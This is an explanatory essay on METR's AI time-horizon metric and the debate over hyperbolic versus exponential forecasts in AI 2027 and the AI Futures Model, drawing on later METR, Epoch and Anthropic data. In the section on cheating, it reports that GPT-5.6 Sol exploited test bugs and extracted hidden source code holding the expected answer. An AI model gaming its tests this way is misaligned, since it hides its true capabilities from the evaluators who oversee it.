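METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on software and AI research tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate at different task lengths. A model's 50% horizon is the task length, measured by the time a person needs, at which the fitted success rate is 50 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

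Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11 percent of the long-run rate, though METR thought growth might have sped up in 2024. Horizons for an 80 percent success rate were about five times shorter and followed a similar trend. Models did much worse on less structured tasks, so a horizon of an hour does not mean a model can do half of all hour-long jobs.

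### The curve in the forecast

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its dates are based on a model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". The paper defines this as an AI system that can do the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer.

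Their simpler method extends METR's trend until the 80% horizon is long enough for such a system. It starts from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80 percent range of 2.5 to 9 months. The doubling time can then stay the same, shrink by 10 percent with each doubling, or grow by 10 percent with each doubling. Lifland gave the shrinking case a 45 percent probability and Jurkovic 40 percent. Both gave the growing case 10 percent.

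If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

Counting from March 2025, the date of the doubling-time estimate, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. With a first doubling of 2.5 months the date is April 2027, and with nine months it is September 2032. Solving for the horizon H after t months gives

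H = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.6

This is a hyperbola with a growth exponent p of about 1.15, so the feedback is weak.

The forecasters needed the curve to hold only up to a finite horizon. Jurkovic thought an 80% horizon of 1.5 working months would be enough for a superhuman coder, while Lifland thought the horizon would have to be ten working years. The hyperbola reaches these horizons in August 2027 and April 2028. An exponential with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months reaches them in December 2028 and April 2031. Lifland's horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but the hyperbola reaches it less than eight months later.

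The full model then adds time for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and includes the effect of AI speeding up research along the way. Both forecasters' medians from this method were in 2027. Their overall forecasts, which were also based on other methods and outside factors, had medians of 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

### titotal's objections

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Titotal argued that "superexponential" could describe infinitely many curves, and that the forecasters had given little reason to choose one that always reaches infinity.

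The time until the horizon becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by the percentage by which each successive doubling time shrinks, so it doesn't depend on the starting horizon. When one reader changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. On the hyperbola alone, the horizon takes 44 of the 45 months to rise from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes, then grows from 15 minutes to infinity in the last month.

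Lifland and Jurkovic had offered several reasons to expect acceleration. METR's data showed a doubling time of about 3.5 months since 2024, half the long-run figure. They also thought that a person who can do a one-month project needs few extra skills to do a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two is harder. Elsewhere, *AI 2027* suggested that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each of those steps is roughly six doublings. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, six doublings later a doubling takes about 53 percent as long (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53), which is close to that guess.

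titotal accepted the arithmetic but doubted the guess. An amateur can often finish a week-long job by following tutorials, while a year-long one usually requires years of experience, and AI models have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The recent speed-up was weak evidence for this particular curve because it rested on few models. METR had itself suggested that the speed-up could be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

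The forecasters also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. The delay was reportedly seven months for GPT-4 and only one for Grok 3. titotal pointed out that this counts against their case, because shrinking delays bunch release dates together and make progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

titotal next fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable constants. One was the forecasters' hyperbola, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and a reduction of 8.4 percent. The other accelerates without ever reaching infinity, because its exponent is quadratic in time. The two were almost indistinguishable over the data. By 2030, the hyperbola gives an infinite horizon and the quadratic curve a horizon of a few months.

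In another comparison, titotal showed six curves, each defensible depending on which data points one trusts. The table gives the dates when each curve reaches the two forecasters' requirements.

| Curve | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20 percent shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 hyperbola with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
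| Quadratic exponent | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-shaped curve that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these. The early dates in the second row also come from the way the model lets AI speed up research. The model applies that effect to every curve, including the one it calls exponential, which therefore accelerates too.

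### The corrections and what they left unchanged

In a long reply in late 2025, the AI Futures team agreed that many curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up was not strong evidence for their own. They had paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes.

The largest mistake titotal found was in the effect of AI on research speed. The model set this at 1.1 times the unaided speed in early 2025, and Lifland expected about 8.5 times with a superhuman coder. The code used the geometric mean of the two, about 3.1, as the halfway value. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the gain above 1 the same way, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a speed of about 1.9. titotal had noticed a problem when running the model backwards gave a speed of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI was slowing researchers down.

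Fixing this error delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections together, including a few that the team found, moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to November 2029. This nearly doubled the wait, since the original median was 28 months after the forecast came out. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent.

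With the bug fixed, the hyperbola also fits METR's older data much better, and the exponential fits worse. The team called this partly luck, because they had not checked how the model performed on past data before publishing it.

The corrections did not affect the 45-month limit, which depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 percent reduction. The team replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the doubling time depends on how capable the AI already is. By that rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years. This answers the objection about nanoseconds, but the forecaster then has to know where on the curve AI is today. The only evidence for that is the current doubling time, which could be anywhere between 3.5 and 7 months based on METR's data.

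### What an infinite horizon would mean

The team's main argument for a hyperbola is based on METR's definition of the horizon, which measures a task's length by the time people need to do it. If an AI system is better than people at tasks of every length, its success rate may never fall to 80 percent, which would make its 80 percent horizon infinite. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to reach infinity at that amount. The team now thinks it should have given accelerating growth a probability above 45 percent.

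A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a superhuman system needs only a horizon longer than anything one person could achieve in a lifetime, which is long, but an exponential can reach it. The team replied that the success rate might level off as tasks get longer. Suppose a person succeeds at a very long task in 2% of attempts. An AI system that can make 100 independent attempts of that quality, and can recognise a success, will succeed 87% of the time. If this holds at every length, the system's 80% horizon is infinite.

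Ord's explanation is that an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of this kind, not infinite intelligence. A simple model shows why. Suppose an AI system has the same small chance h of making a fatal mistake for each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate on a task of L minutes is e^(−hL), so its 50% horizon is

ln 2 / h

Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, and the horizon is infinite only when the error rate is zero. If the error rate fell in a straight line to zero, the horizon would follow a hyperbola, for the same reason that a falling lag produces one. In the AI Futures version, a system can fail at nearly a fifth of all tasks and still have an infinite 80% horizon, as long as its failure rate stops rising with task length.

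On either account, a finite improvement in the system produces an infinite time horizon. A hyperbola in time horizons is therefore easier to justify than one in compute, which would require an infinite number of chips. The date when the time horizon becomes infinite is also less alarming, because nothing else about the system has to become unlimited.

The argument doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. The horizon could grow exponentially for years and shoot up only when AI is already close to superhuman. The team considers this possible but expects the acceleration to show earlier. Lifland guesses that it becomes substantial when horizons are between weeks and months, and he found that the chosen curve accelerates too much at short horizons to match that guess. If he is right, METR's data so far provide little evidence about the acceleration, since they cover horizons of seconds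 to hours.

### From calendar dates to effective compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the original forecast in December 2025. It makes the horizon a function of effective compute instead of calendar time. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the previous one. The team's central value for d is 0.92, so the horizon becomes infinite after 1/(1 − 0.92), or 12.5, times as many tenfold increases as the first doubling needs.

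Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes a threefold increase in effective compute. The horizon then becomes infinite after an increase of 3^12.5, or about 900,000-fold. That takes about six years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and twelve and a half years if growth slows to threefold a year. Slower progress in chips or algorithms, or slower growth in spending, would therefore delay the forecast date. The horizon can become infinite even if effective compute grows at a constant rate, because each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller proportional increase in compute than the last.

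The new model's main milestone is an "automated coder" that could replace a company's entire coding staff. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, ran the model on his settings with a pure exponential instead of a hyperbola, the milestone moved back five years, to 2034. With the shorter doubling time of about four months since 2024, even an exponential reached it in 2030. Much of the disagreement over dates is therefore about the current growth rate, and a forecaster can expect such a system soon without assuming a curve that reaches infinity in finite time.

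With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 under the hyperbola in the old model. About two years of the difference came from a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone. The rest came in roughly equal parts from updated settings, slower expected growth in compute and staff, and a limit on experiments that the old model had ignored.

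Kokotajlo also doubted that the speed-up since 2024 was the start of the hyperbola. Scores on other benchmarks had also been rising faster, and nobody expects those to reach infinity. Companies had also begun spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, made the same argument and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending.

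### Testing the curve on METR's later data

The next table shows the predicted 80% horizon, in hours, for three curves that each start at 15 minutes in March 2025. It leaves out any extra speed-up from AI research.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| November 2026 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 12 |
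| December 2027 | 6.6 | 40 | 1,500 |
| December 2028 | 22 | 256 | infinite |

Data from 2025 could not separate the last two columns. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, METR measured an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) started an online discussion of the result, in which one commenter called it strong evidence against the AI 2027 model because the forecast's graph showed four hours by the end of the year. But the graph did not come from the model. The team later found that its code had shortened the time for each doubling of the horizon's logarithm, which produces a much steeper curve. The GPT-5 result was therefore evidence against the graph but gave no information about the hyperbola.

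In January 2026 METR moved to a new set of tasks that included more long ones. METR (2026) found that the 50% horizon on these tasks had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The figure for the years since 2023 had been 165 days with the old tasks, so part of the apparent change in pace came from changing the test. The new tasks also raised GPT-5's measured 50% horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes.

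The three doubling times establish that growth was faster after 2024 than before, but they can't show whether it has continued to speed up. They get shorter as the starting date gets later, as they would under hyperbolic growth, and a straight line through them, with each placed in the middle of its period, reaches zero in mid-2027. But they would also get shorter if the growth rate had increased only once, because each later starting date leaves out more of the slow years. The periods also overlap, so the three figures are not independent measurements.

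METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, published in March 2026, corrected an error, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. A cut of that size removes about a third of a doubling. At the 89-day doubling time, horizons double about eight times in two years, so the correction hardly changes the trend.

The lack of long tasks is a much larger problem. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or nearly 11 months of growth at the 89-day doubling time.

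Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought that was much too low. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, so Opus 4.6 was well ahead of it. Opus 4.6's result is evidence against a return to the seven-month doubling time, but it is consistent with both a faster exponential and a hyperbola.

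METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considers measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks. If 50% horizons are still about five times as long as 80% horizons, the 4.5-month exponential in the table gives about 27 hours for November 2026 and the hyperbola about 60. Both are above the 16-hour limit, so METR's tasks stopped giving reliable measurements just as the two curves began to separate. Kokotajlo had worried about this in 2025, because longer tasks are more expensive to build and time.

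Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had tried with the same software. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) based its capability tests on five separate tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

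The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses the same kind of measure for hacking tasks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it found the latest models above the earlier exponential trend, which is evidence that growth has sped up. It also estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, close to the 4.5 months Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed. To tell whether growth has settled at a new constant rate or is still accelerating, the institute would need several more models that score well below the limit of its own tasks.

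### Epoch's index and a single break

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better test because it can keep rising after one of its benchmarks reaches its limit. Its scale is roughly logarithmic, so gaining the same number of points each year corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. If growth were faster than exponential, the yearly gain would increase.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, finds that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The growth rate therefore rose once and has been nearly constant for two years, which fits a piecewise exponential. A hyperbola fits poorly because one that matched the 2024 jump should show another clear rise in the growth rate by now.

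A few selected models can still give the impression of steady acceleration, but a difference of one or two points in a single model's score would change the pattern. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The gains between them were about 9, 12 and 16 points a year. The period from GPT-4 to o1 includes 13 months before the break, and the last rate is only slightly above Epoch's rate for the whole period since the break.

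The constant rate of growth on this index up to September 2026 also counts against the prediction that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up much of the spending. Reinforcement learning may still have started the 2024 speed-up, but the speed-up has lasted longer than a brief boost would.

### A second speed-up at Anthropic

The strongest evidence for continuing acceleration comes from models that the public cannot use. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. That earlier period began in March 2024, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so the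 increase comes on top of most of the speed-up that Epoch dates to April 2024.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called this figure very uncertain. Allowing for problems with the index, it thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3- to 3-fold. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

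Outsiders can't properly check the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but argues that the newer unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. If METR dated unreleased models by the end of training and earlier ones by release, part of that increase would come from the dates, for the reason titotal gave. A three-month shift over one year would make growth look a third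 faster, too little to explain a near doubling.

The result is also compatible with Epoch's nearly constant rate for the best public models. Companies may be holding back their strongest models for longer, and a single company can improve faster than the field while it catches up with its rivals. Data on unreleased models from OpenAI and Google would help distinguish between these explanations.

Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI 2027 curve or an extension of METR's trend predicts. Real work has fewer clear instructions and automatic checks than benchmark tasks, which explains why horizons on it are shorter, but not why they should grow more slowly. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a trend, but these tasks are closer than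 benchmark tasks to what a superhuman coder would have to do.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

A hyperbola drawn from METR's central estimate gives a similar date. If we place each growth rate at the midpoint of its period, a straight line through the two doubling times reaches zero in September 2027. The 95 percent range for the speed-up gives dates from January 2027 to November 2028. As with training compute, any two doubling times produce a date if the second is shorter than the first.

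The next year should be more informative. If the growth rate changed only once, in October 2025, Anthropic's models will gain about 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old rate by October 2027. If the growth rate rises by another 90 percent, they will gain about 3.6 years' worth. If progress follows the hyperbola, the gain has no upper limit.
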